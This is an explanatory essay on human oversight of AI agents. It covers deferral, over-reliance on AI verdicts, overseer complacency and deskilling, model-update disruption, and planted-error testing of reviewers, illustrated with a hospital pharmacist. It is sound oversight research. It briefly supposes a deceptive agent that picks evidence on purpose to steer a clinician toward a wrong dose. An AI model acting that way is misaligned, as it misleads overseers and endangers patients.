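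In one deception case, a chatbot told a user that their "demographic trend" made an eating disorder statistically less likely, which assumed the user was male. When the user asked about this, the chatbot replied that it had no information about their gender. All three unassisted people recognized the reply as deceptive. Sonnet's candidates included this reading, but two of the three assisted people chose the other candidate, that the reply was truthful.

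The subtasks were meant to direct people's effort to the parts where the AI needed help. But on questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the subtasks and left none blank in most sessions, so people were mainly reviewing its answers. Subtasks could also mislead people. On a question about a Danish film director, three people started from different facts that Gemini had filled in and arrived at three different wrong directors. Gemini's own final answer, which they never saw, was correct.

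These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. On the household robot tasks, only 11 people provided all the unassisted answers, so a few careful participants could have made a large difference. Shi and colleagues also sorted the questions by answers the models had given separately, which sometimes differed from the help people saw.

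But a less able group would normally do worse on every kind of question. The assisted panels did worse where the AI was wrong and better where it was right, as we would expect if people were following the AI. We can therefore be more confident about the direction of the effect than about its size.

### Why deferral worked better in one study

Deferral looks worse in Shi and colleagues' results than in Jain and colleagues' partly because of how Shi and colleagues measured it. Their deferral results were on average 0.3 points below the better partner, but that average covers 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing, including pairings with assisted people. It also compares each result with whichever partner did better on that dataset, and a real team wouldn't always know which partner that was. When Sonnet deferred to unassisted people, accuracy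 across all the test questions rose by about a point.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested deferral with GPT-5-mini on another mixture of knowledge, reading, reasoning and deception questions. In the table, its result is between those of the other two studies.

| Questions | People alone | AI alone | AI deferring to unassisted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking sentences | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
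| Mixed questions, GPT-5-mini | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Safety-related questions, Sonnet | 64.6% | 67.0% | 68.0% |

All three gains are small. The gain with GPT-5-mini is about four questions out of 952, too few to distinguish from chance. People there were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of all questions, so there was less to gain than in Shi and colleagues' study.

The results agree most where the tasks were most similar. One of Shi and colleagues' datasets consisted of factual questions that require a web search. Sonnet answered 81.2 percent of these correctly and unassisted people 80.4 percent, and deferral raised accuracy to as much as 86.2 percent. Gemini alone answered 89.2 percent correctly, and deferral added almost nothing. Deferral therefore seems well suited to checking facts, provided the AI isn't already far better than the people.

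Deferral also needs a confidence measure that picks out the AI's errors. In Jain and colleagues' study, the 15 percent of sentences with the lowest confidence contained about 47 percent of the errors. On the deception tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The least confident 15 percent of those cases would contain about 15 percent of the errors, so sending them to people would be no better than sending a random sample.

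Shi and colleagues saw the same problem with unsafe instructions to household robots. One rule kept the AI's answer unless the people's confidence was higher, where confidence meant how much repeated answers agreed. On 39 of these instructions, the people were right, but the rule kept Sonnet's wrong answer because Sonnet had given it all five times.

An alternative is to sort questions by kind, and the study with GPT-5-mini suggested some rules for this. People did better on simple facts they could look up and on conversations where an AI tried to manipulate someone, while the AI did better on chains of reasoning and technical threats. Shi and colleagues wrote such rules into instructions for a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and chose whether it or a person should answer. Average accuracy was about a point below the AI's alone, a difference that could be due to chance.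 Directory entries learned from one model and one set of tasks may be wrong for another.

### What the assistance contained

The findings on assistance conflict less than they seem to. Jain and colleagues' most successful assistance gave people quotes and let them draw their own conclusions. Both of Shi and colleagues' methods showed people the AI's answers, so they were closer to the assistance that caused over-reliance in the fact-checking study. Neither method gave people evidence alone, an approach Shi and colleagues recommend as a starting point for further work.

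Access to search probably mattered too. Jain and colleagues' checker quoted real web pages, while Shi and colleagues' assistants had no search engine and relied on what the models had learned in training. On the factual questions that call for a search, panels' accuracy fell from 80.4 to 53.3 percent when they saw Sonnet's candidates. A plausible list of names may have stopped people from looking up the answer, although the researchers don't know how many people used the web.

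The study with GPT-5-mini offers a partial comparison, because its assistant could search. Participants saw the two most likely answers to questions on which the AI had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did no worse than without help, and possibly a little better. But people without help answered only 28.4 percent of these questions correctly, so they had few correct answers that the AI could lead them to change.

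Breaking work into subtasks can fail even when people don't copy the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, this method got none of 17 deception cases right. The AI had divided the conversations into questions by topic, such as gardening advice, and included no question about whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Similarly, a pharmacist given a list of small programming questions to check a dosing calculator could answer them all without anyone checking whether the doses were safe.

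Jain and colleagues' good results with quotes may not carry over to judging whether an agent is deceptive. A fact-checker can compare a sentence with an independent website, whereas someone judging deception may have only the agent's own messages and actions. An AI assistant could highlight suspicious lines, but the highlighting would suggest a verdict, and it isn't clear what evidence without a verdict would look like here.

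### When to hand over a case and what to show

An AI should hand over a case when the person is more likely to be right about it. The fact-checking results suggest when that is true and what the AI should show the person. The table below varies only how often the AI is right. It assumes that people always respond to the AI's correct and incorrect conclusions as the less practiced group did on the 280 sentences.

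| AI's chance of being right | AI alone | Person with evidence | Person with evidence, reasoning and verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 73% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 76% |
| 90% | 90% | 78% | 82% |

When the AI's chance of being right is below about 74 percent, a person with evidence is the most accurate. Above about 76 percent, the AI is more accurate by itself. Showing the person the AI's verdict and reasoning is best only between those figures, and by less than a percentage point. When the AI is unsure enough to need a person, its verdicts mislead that person too often, and by the time they are reliable enough to help, the AI could usually answer the case itself.

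These numbers are rough. People would probably do better on the easier sentences, where the AI is more confident, and a majority vote among several people would do better than one person. But Jain and colleagues found something similar when they varied the threshold in their third wave. No form of assistance made it worthwhile to send people sentences on which the AI was more than 75 percent confident, and verdicts never produced the best result.

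Shi and colleagues' most successful use of assistance fits the same pattern, since it helped people a great deal without making them more accurate than the AI. On test questions about when laws or medical facts justify treating groups of people differently, unassisted panels were right 37.9 percent of the time. Sonnet's candidate answers raised the panels' accuracy to 69.0 percent, but Sonnet alone scored 84.5 percent. Gemini's subtasks raised the panels' accuracy to 72.4 percent, the same as Gemini scored alone.

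Some decisions about household robots should also go to a person, no matter how confident the AI is. On tasks that specified the objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted. People also refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted. If a needless refusal does much less harm than a dangerous action, it would make sense to give people a veto over every instruction the AI accepts.

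When the agent is unsure of a dose and leaves the decision to the pharmacist, it could show her the patient's recent blood results, with dates and units, and the relevant passage from the dosing guide. It should leave out the dose it would have chosen. If she knows the drug well, she may not need the passage, since practiced fact-checkers gained nothing from the AI's quotes.

An agent that withholds its verdict should still warn the clinician when it detects something odd. For example, it can point out that a patient's last blood result was 440 and today's is 5. The clinician can then recognize the change of units herself, without the agent telling her what dose to give.

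The agent still influences her through the evidence it selects. If it has arrived at the wrong dose, it may pick passages that support that dose, and a deceptive agent could do so on purpose. In the fact-checking study, a program confirmed that each quote came from the web page, but it couldn't assess whether the page was reliable or the quote relevant. The hospital could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what the screen shows for each kind of case, so that she always sees the latest blood result and its units, even if the agent doesn't select them.

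## Does relying on an AI partner make overseers less watchful or less skilled?

People tend to check a system less once it has proved reliable, especially when they are busy. There is also some evidence that they learn less about a task when an AI does part of it. There is less evidence that experts lose skills they already had, and much of it comes from one study of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Overseers who have stopped checking need a different remedy from those who check but can't recognize errors.

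### Not looking, never learning and forgetting

Suppose the dosing calculator recommends a full dose for a patient with failing kidneys, and the pharmacist approves it. She may have only glanced at the screen because the last 300 recommendations were fine. This is complacency, which means checking an automated system less because one expects it to be right. Or she may have looked carefully without knowing that the laboratory had changed its units, because the calculator had always handled them. Or perhaps she could have worked out the dose by hand two years ago, but has approved the calculator's doses ever since and has forgotten how.

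Telling an overseer that there is a mistake on the page, and giving her as long as she likes to find it, can help show whether she missed it through complacency or lack of knowledge. She will probably find it if she was complacent, but extra time won't help much if she never learned what she needed to know or has forgotten it. Only a record of her earlier work can show whether she once knew it.

Transactive memory theory predicts that the overseer won't learn what the agent knows, and under the theory this is a normal way to save effort. She only needs to know whom to ask, like the person looking for candles in Wegner's blackout, and she can use the saved effort to learn about new drugs.

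But the saving depends on her only having to retrieve the knowledge. A person who asks a partner where the candles are finds out within a minute whether the partner was right. An overseer has to judge the answer, often before a mistake would show. From the entry "the agent knows about the units", the pharmacist knows whom to ask but has nothing to compare the answer with. So a division of labor that gets things done well can leave her unable to check the agent's part.

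### Why reliable systems get less attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain complacency mainly by attention. It appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one and people shift their attention away from what the machine is handling. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't eliminate it.

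Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues showed the pattern in a flight simulator in 1993. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

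By this account, the pharmacist is most at risk of missing an error on a busy afternoon with an agent that hasn't made a mistake for months, even if she is good at her job.

A recent experiment with a coding agent suggests that inattention is only part of the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each wrote six small programs with an agent's help. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed a test that everyone had to run, and in the remaining two it was wrong but passed. The instructions warned that the test covered only basic functions. In one task, for example, the program had to subtract refunds from a customer's bill, and the faulty version ignored them.

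People fixed 28 of the 71 faults that the test didn't reveal. They failed to fix the other 43, and after 34 of those failures they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| How far people got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked something the task's requirements put at risk | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the fault | 35 |
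| Recognized the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(People fixed the other two faults without this kind of targeted checking.)

Only 6 of the 43 failures came from relying on the required test alone. In 23 more, people checked further, but too generally to help, such as by rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. Some of these checks were probably halfhearted, but a person who doesn't know what could go wrong with refunds would do much the same however hard she tried. In five cases, people had output that exposed the fault but didn't understand what it meant.

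Skill also seems to have mattered. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17 percent, although the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The order of the tasks gives a hint of complacency. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. That single success may have restored their trust. I wouldn't put much weight on this result, because those 11 tasks came from six people, and participants overall caught hidden faults about as often before a visible failure (39 percent) as after one (40 percent).

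The experiment also had no condition without the agent, so it can't show that people were less watchful than they would have been with a colleague's code or their own. Some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

Their behavior does resemble the habits of people who oversee agents for a living. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. People keep using these shortcuts because they save a lot of time and are usually right.

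### What people don't bother to remember

The best-known evidence that people fail to learn what a machine stores comes from *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011). Participants typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed it would save the statements remembered fewer of them than those who believed it would erase them. Telling participants to try to remember the statements made no significant difference.

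In another of their experiments, the computer saved each statement in a folder with a dull name, such as "facts" or "items". People remembered the folders better than the statements, much as the theory predicts. But the comparison is a little unfair, because there were only a few folder names and a guess could be right.

The paper's reputation for not replicating is only partly deserved. In 2018, Camerer and colleagues tried to repeat 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. One of the failures was an experiment from this paper that tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. People had to name the colors of words, and in the original they were slower with words like "Google" after hard questions. A second attempt in 2020 also found no conclusive evidence for that effect. Neither attempt tested whether people forget what a computer has saved.

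Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, found this effect among people whose practice session had shown that the computer saved files reliably, but no sign of this effect when practice had shown that saving was unreliable. This fits a sensible division of labor, in which people stop memorizing things once they have reason to trust the computer to keep them. It also means that a more dependable agent can be expected to leave its overseer knowing less about the agent's half of the work.

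The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that the 2011 experiments didn't involve the internet, and that notebooks or friends might have had the same effect. This is a fair objection to headlines about Google ruining memory, but not to transactive memory theory, which began with what people rely on their friends and partners to remember.

Relying on an external store can also free people to remember other things. In earlier experiments, Storm and a colleague found that people who saved one file before studying another remembered the second file better. The pharmacist may therefore know as much in total as she would without the agent, but about different things. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 35 studies, Gong and Yang found that people who already know more seem less prone to the effect. If that holds for overseers, the pharmacist would keep learning about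 drugs but learn least about code, where she most needs to learn.

Two other findings are more worrying for someone who has to check stored information. Risko and colleagues secretly altered information that people had saved, and they often failed to notice and then remembered the false version as their own. In nine experiments by Fisher and colleagues, people who had searched for information online overestimated how much they knew on their own. An overseer who made these mistakes would have a gap in her knowledge and be wrong about where it was.

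All of these studies gave people information they could look up, and most used trivia. An AI agent does the work in addition to storing the facts, so an overseer may have even less occasion to learn them. But she has a professional reason to care about them, which people don't have with trivia.

### When everyone takes the same advice

In 2021, Fügener and colleagues studied what happens to a group of people who all get advice from the same AI. Using a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation, they found that the advice made individuals more accurate but also made their answers more alike, which left less "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that the AI doesn't. In the simulation, groups with AI advice did far worse than groups without it.

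AI advice can make each person in a group more accurate while making the group's majority vote less accurate. Suppose five people are each right 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote will be right about 84 percent of the time. Now suppose they all get advice from the same AI, and each becomes 80 percent accurate, but they all make the same mistakes. The majority will then be right only 80 percent of the time.

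When a hospital has two pharmacists approve each dose, it assumes they will make different mistakes. If both look at the agent's recommendation first, they are more likely to make the same mistakes, so the second approval adds less protection than it seems to. Neither pharmacist could notice this from her own results.

The study measured people's answers while the AI's advice was available, so it doesn't show that they forgot what they knew. Their answers might have varied as much as before without the advice. Fügener and colleagues also found that they could reduce the loss of variety, for instance by giving different people different advice.

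### Learning to program with an AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI help stops people from learning. The participants were 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, who knew Python but not Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They completed two tasks with Trio, and a random half had an AI assistant that could write the code for them. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

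The programmers who had the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without it (p = .01). The assistant group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about debugging, which is close to what an overseer does. The programmers without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which may be how they learned.

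The experiment assigned the assistant at random, so it is strong evidence that having the assistant reduced learning. It measured learning over about an hour, with a quiz immediately afterward. It doesn't show how much either group would have known a month later, or whether people with the assistant would have caught up once they used the library at work.

Some people learned a lot while using the AI. Those who asked it to explain things, or asked follow-up questions about the code it had written, scored much better than those who had it do the work for them. But participants chose how to use the AI, and curious people might have done well either way.

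An older experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) found no such loss. They taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, about half of whom could have an AI write code for them. After each exercise in writing code, everyone had to modify some code by hand. A week later, the learners who had used the AI did slightly better on a test without it, though the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps modifying code made them work out what the AI had written, but this is only a guess because the two experiments differ in so many other ways.

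Neither experiment involved overseers. But whenever the agent writes code for the pharmacist, she is in the same position as Shen and Tamkin's programmers, except that she started out knowing much less. She probably won't learn much programming by approving the agent's work.

### Endoscopists without their AI

Loss of skill is harder to study, because researchers need to know how good people were before they started using AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, had that information for four centers in Poland that began using AI in late 2021 to spot polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors then did some colonoscopies with the AI and some without it, depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done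 without it in the three months after.

The usual measure of a doctor's skill here is the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. That share was 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterward. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were highly experienced, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

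The result alarmed many people and deserves to be taken seriously, but the study compared one winter with the autumn before, and it had no comparison group of hospitals that went without AI over the same months. Anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the drop. For example, the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed.

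Another reason for doubt is that when the doctors did use the AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is also lower than before it arrived. AI of this kind usually raises detection. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. If the patients had fewer adenomas, the true loss of skill would be smaller than 6 points and might be nothing.

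Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less watchful rather than less skilled. Three months is a short time for someone who has done thousands of colonoscopies to forget what a polyp looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark polyps on the screen, and searched less actively when it was off. That would be a form of complacency, which a doctor could presumably correct much faster than a loss of skill. Testing doctors on recorded colonoscopies, with their knowledge that they were being examined, could help distinguish the two.

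The study is a warning to the pharmacist about the table of doses, which has seemed the safe half of her work. She is good at spotting bad doses because she has spent years calculating them. If the agent now calculates them all, nobody knows how long she will keep that skill.

### What workers and students report

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 tasks they had done with AI in their ordinary work. Workers reported less critical thinking on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI. They reported more when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task or judge the AI's output.

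Akgun and Toker surveyed 891 college students, 645 in the United States and 246 in Türkiye, about how they shared work with AI. Students were more likely to report thinking critically about the work if they divided and coordinated it more deliberately, or if they actively reworked what the AI gave them. Familiarity with AI had no direct link to critical thinking once the researchers accounted for those two habits. They conclude that how people organize their work with AI matters more than how familiar they are with it.

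That result is encouraging for transactive memory theory, but the links are weak. Differences in how students divided the work were associated with about 3 percent of the variation in reported critical thinking, and differences in reworking with about 2 percent. Students' trust in the AI's knowledge had almost no link to reported critical thinking. This may not conflict with the workers' survey, where confidence in the AI mattered. Akgun and Toker combined confidence in oneself, in the AI and in one's ability to judge it into a single score, so opposite effects could have canceled out.

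The study measured critical thinking with one yes-or-no question about whether the student had *ever* reflected on the AI's output during the task. Students who said yes also had to pick out what they had done. A student who worked with the AI for three hours had more chances to do this at least once than one who used it for five minutes. Students who let the AI's draft shape their work were also slightly more likely to say yes, which would be odd if the question measured independent thought, but not if it partly measured how much they had used the AI.

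Surveys like these can't show what causes what. Dividing work deliberately may make students think more critically, students who already think critically may be more likely to divide work deliberately, or conscientious students may do both. Akgun and Toker's statistical model assumes an order of events, which they say data from a single point in time can't confirm. The workers' survey has the same problem. Workers may think less because they trust the AI, or they may trust it on easy tasks, where there is less to think about.

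People's reports of careful checking may also be a poor guide to who checks carefully. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more thorough than others did not reliably spend longer or run more checks. The ratings were informative only within one person, as each participant tended to give a higher rating after tasks on which they had done more than usual. A survey that asks each student once can only compare different people. The workers' survey is a little better because it covered about three tasks per person, but it still relied on their own reports of how much thinking they did.

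A survey taken at a single point in time can't show whether the pharmacist has become less watchful, because that requires knowing how watchful she was before.

### When it makes sense to check less

Some researchers object to calling any of this complacency. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a person watching several instruments should look less often at one that rarely fails, so she will miss some of its faults even if she divides her attention perfectly. By this standard, a missed fault doesn't prove complacency, and researchers have to show that people looked less often than they should have.

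They have a point, as an example shows. Suppose that a check takes the pharmacist 5 minutes and catches 80 percent of errors, and that each error she misses takes an hour to put right. If the agent is wrong one time in five, a check saves on average 0.2 × 0.8 × 60 minutes, or nearly 10 minutes, so it is worth doing. If the agent is wrong one time in fifty, a check saves only about 1 minute and still takes 5, so the hospital should want her to stop checking.

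The conclusion depends heavily on how much harm an error does. If a wrong dose does as much harm as the loss of 1,000 hours, the same 5-minute check is worth doing even when the agent is wrong only once in about 10,000 cases. But skipping the check saves the pharmacist time and puts the patient, not her, at risk of an overdose. On a busy day, even a pharmacist who cares about her patients can be expected to feel the time saved more than that risk.

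The calculation also depends on whether she can find the error. If she can't read the code, the 80 percent becomes zero, and checking is never worth her time. Approving the code unread is then rational for her, but that doesn't give the hospital a reason to count her approval as a check.

When errors are rare, she also can't know how rare they are. If she has properly checked 100 recommendations and found nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval), which may be far too high for a dangerous drug. Recommendations she approved without reading don't count toward the 100, although they probably still add to her trust.

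Errors can also cluster. Suppose the agent makes 200 recommendations a week and on average one in 200 is wrong. If the errors are scattered, about one patient a week gets a wrong dose, and the pharmacist will hear about it soon. But a change of units at the laboratory could produce the same average by making all 200 recommendations wrong in a single week, after nearly four years without a mistake. One competent check that week would expose the fault, but by then the pharmacist would have had good reason to stop checking.

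## How can the division of labor be kept accurate as people and models change?

A team has to keep testing who can judge what, because developers replace AI models within months, overseers learn and forget, and the work changes, as it did when the laboratory changed its units. Several remedies have some supporting evidence, but they all take overseers' time, and a new model can immediately make some of them useless. The team also needs one person responsible for the whole result, or each member may assume that somebody else is checking it.

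Suppose the agent's developer releases a new model that, unlike the old one, reads the hospital's abbreviations perfectly but sometimes mixes up dates. If the pharmacist doesn't update her directory entry for the agent, she will waste time checking the abbreviations and miss the errors in the dates.

### More accurate models that people know less well

An update can make an AI more accurate but its user less successful. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), using an online game in which an AI, Marvin, judged whether objects were defective. Players couldn't judge the objects themselves, but they could learn which ones Marvin got wrong, such as any that were both blue and square. If they accepted Marvin's answer, they earned 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could instead pass the object to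 a perfect problem-solver and earn nothing.

Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first. Halfway through the 150 objects, some players got an update that raised this to 85 percent. These players did better when the update only removed errors, but when it introduced errors in new places, they did worse than players who had no update, until they learned Marvin's new limits.

The payments show how costly this can be. Over 100 objects, a player who knew exactly where the old Marvin failed would accept its 80 right answers and earn $3.20. Suppose the new Marvin makes 15 errors, all on objects she has learned to accept. She now accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 20 cents. Once she learns where the new Marvin fails, she can earn $3.40, so the better model is worth having, but she earns less until then.

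Bansal and colleagues measure the disruption with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Suppose the hospital has saved 200 past coding tasks with known answers. The old agent does 180 of them correctly, and the new one does 188, including 171 of those 180. The compatibility score is 171/180, or 95 percent. The update has fixed 17 errors and introduced 9 that the pharmacist has no reason to expect.

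*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) later found the same problem in language models. Between successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, performance got worse in 22.9 percent of cases. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements that weren't in the prompt. An overseer may have many such requirements without realizing it, because the old model met them without being told to. If the hospital expects the agent to label every blood result with its units, it should put that in the instructions.

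The same update can also improve results for one way of doing a task and worsen them for another. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade how relevant passages were to search queries. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with human graders fell from 55.8 to 35.6 percent under one set of instructions and rose from 39.0 to 45.1 percent under another. People can reasonably disagree about relevance, so a grade that differs from a human's isn't always an error. But a team that had tested its instructions on the old model would have learned little about how well they would work on the new one.

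It would help if software could flag the answers an update had spoiled. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried several warning signs, such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. Confidence was most useful for multiple-choice questions, while the change in probabilities added more on harder math and code. No sign worked best for every task and update. Sheng and Lu tested only small models, and one of their coding tests had just 10 to 17 spoiled answers per update, so the results for code are especially uncertain.

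Developers can make updates less disruptive. Bansal and colleagues added a training penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right. This improved compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy a lot. Researchers at Apple proposed a small add-on to language models for the same purpose in *MUSCLE* (2024). In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), Martinez, Gal and colleagues tailored the training to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20 percent on average and by up to 300 percent for some people. A hospital that buys its agent can't retrain it, but it may be able to keep the old version until it has tested the new one on its saved tasks.

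### Showing people what has changed

People may be slow to correct a directory from experience alone. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) analyzed data from 240 people who each made 30 decisions with an AI. After each decision, they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3 percent of cases, people gave the same estimate as before. Some may have changed their minds too little to report it, and one more success is no reason to change an estimate much. People were more likely to revise their estimates when the result was further from what they expected. Still, if the pharmacist learns about the new model only from the cases she happens to see, it may have to make several errors she didn't expect before she revises her view of it.

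Comparing the old and new versions can speed this up. In Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat's *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), 280 people corrected a simulated agent that collected colored balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. After each round of corrections, the system offered an updated agent, which was sometimes worse. Some people watched both versions on the board they had just corrected the agent on, while others watched them on a board where the two versions' scores differed most. When the update was worse overall, people who saw the board with the largest score difference made the right choice 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.0 percent for those who saw the familiar board.

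Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because they knew the true scores. A hospital usually lacks those scores, but it can run both versions of the agent on its 200 saved tasks and check where the results differ. If seven of the nine new errors involve dates, the pharmacist can correct her directory entry in a few minutes. She would need to see the differences as doses for sample patients, though, because she wouldn't understand the code.

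The same cases would be good for teaching overseers the AI's strengths and weaknesses. Marvin's players did better as they learned where it failed, and Bansal and colleagues report that players learned this more easily when the errors followed a simple, consistent rule. A language model's errors may not follow such a rule, so the training could give overseers false confidence about cases it doesn't cover. The hospital would also have to revise the training for each new model.

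### Judging before seeing the advice

Overseers can keep using their own judgment by deciding before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of holding back advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, while others had to make a choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them.

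| Picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Holding back the advice more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people without AI. But their overall accuracy barely changed. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 percent, which would cancel out most of the gain. Holding back advice therefore makes most sense when missing an error does far more harm than rejecting good advice, as with a dangerous drug.

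The figures combine all three ways of holding back advice, and Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable difference between them, so we can't conclude from the experiment that deciding first is better than simply waiting. Besides taking more time, these systems seemed more complex to people. The people who most liked and trusted the AI also tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose the version its pharmacist preferred might well choose the wrong one.

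People relied too much on the AI in the fact-checking experiments, which is another reason to hide an AI's verdict until the overseer has formed her own view. Recording her initial decisions also shows how well she does without help. If the pharmacist's own doses become less accurate, the hospital can see it even while the final doses she chooses with the agent's help remain good.

Regular work without AI produces the same kind of record and may preserve skill, though the Polish colonoscopy study is only weak evidence that experts lose skill without such work. Practice can also change which help is useful to an overseer, as it did for the fact-checkers, so the hospital should keep updating both her record and the help she gets.

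If the agent is better than the pharmacist at some doses, making her work without it could harm patients. She could instead practice on ten past cases a week with known outcomes, which would take 50 minutes at five minutes each. This practice would help her keep a skill she already has, but it wouldn't teach her to read code.

### Planted errors and random review

An overseer's approvals don't show whether she would have noticed a mistake. To find out, the hospital can insert known errors into real pieces of work and mix these in with her other cases. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

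Planted errors might also keep overseers alert by making even a very reliable agent seem less consistent, much as varying reliability did in the 1993 flight simulator experiment. But overseers may then watch more closely than they would if errors were rare, so their scores may overstate how well they will oversee the agent if the team stops planting errors.

The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real ones. People can write only the mistakes they think of, so real past errors are a good source, and the hospital should add new kinds after each update. It should tell overseers that some cases are tests, and its software must remove every planted error before the work reaches a patient, whatever the overseer decides. The hospital also has to count needless objections, because an overseer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

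To estimate how many real errors the agent makes when it is confident, the hospital needs overseers to review a random sample of those decisions, and it needs to plant errors to measure what share the overseers catch. If overseers find 6 real errors in the sample but catch only half of the planted ones, the sample probably contains about 12 real errors.

### A team that reviews coding agents

Suppose the hospital now has several coding agents, which make 400 changes a week to its software. The pharmacist, the database engineer and a web developer review the changes. The pharmacist checks changes to doses by looking at the results for sample patients. The three reviewers have a combined 40 hours a week for this, and each review takes 15 minutes, so they can review 160 of the 400 changes.

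| Use of the reviewers' time | Items a week | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| All changes to doses or the laboratory feed | 80 | 20 |
| Other changes the agents are least sure of | 30 | 7.5 |
| Random sample of the remaining 290 changes | 20 | 5 |
| Planted errors | 16 | 4 |
| Practice without AI | 14 | 3.5 |

Testing and practice take 7.5 hours, almost a fifth of the budget. In return, the hospital gets results for 200 planted errors in about three months. Suppose the reviewers catch 140, or 70 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 64 and 76 percent.

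That average hides large differences between topics. In the table below, each topic has 50 planted errors. The hospital also gave the web developer the errors from the two topics with the worst results, which took another 25 hours.

| Topic | Assigned reviewer | Caught by assigned reviewer | Caught by web developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | Pharmacist | 47 | Not tested |
| Laboratory feed | Database engineer | 45 | Not tested |
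| Access to patient records | Database engineer | 34 | 45 |
| Programs that update the same record at once | Database engineer | 14 | 11 |

Suppose that, in a test on changes affecting access to patient records, the web developer caught 13 errors that the engineer missed, and the engineer caught 2 that the developer missed. If they were equally good at finding these errors, a split this uneven would happen less than 1 percent of the time, so the hospital should reassign the review of these changes to the developer. It should still repeat the test with new errors, because it chose this topic for the engineer's low score, which may have been partly bad luck. It should also check that the developer doesn't reject many more sound changes than the engineer does.

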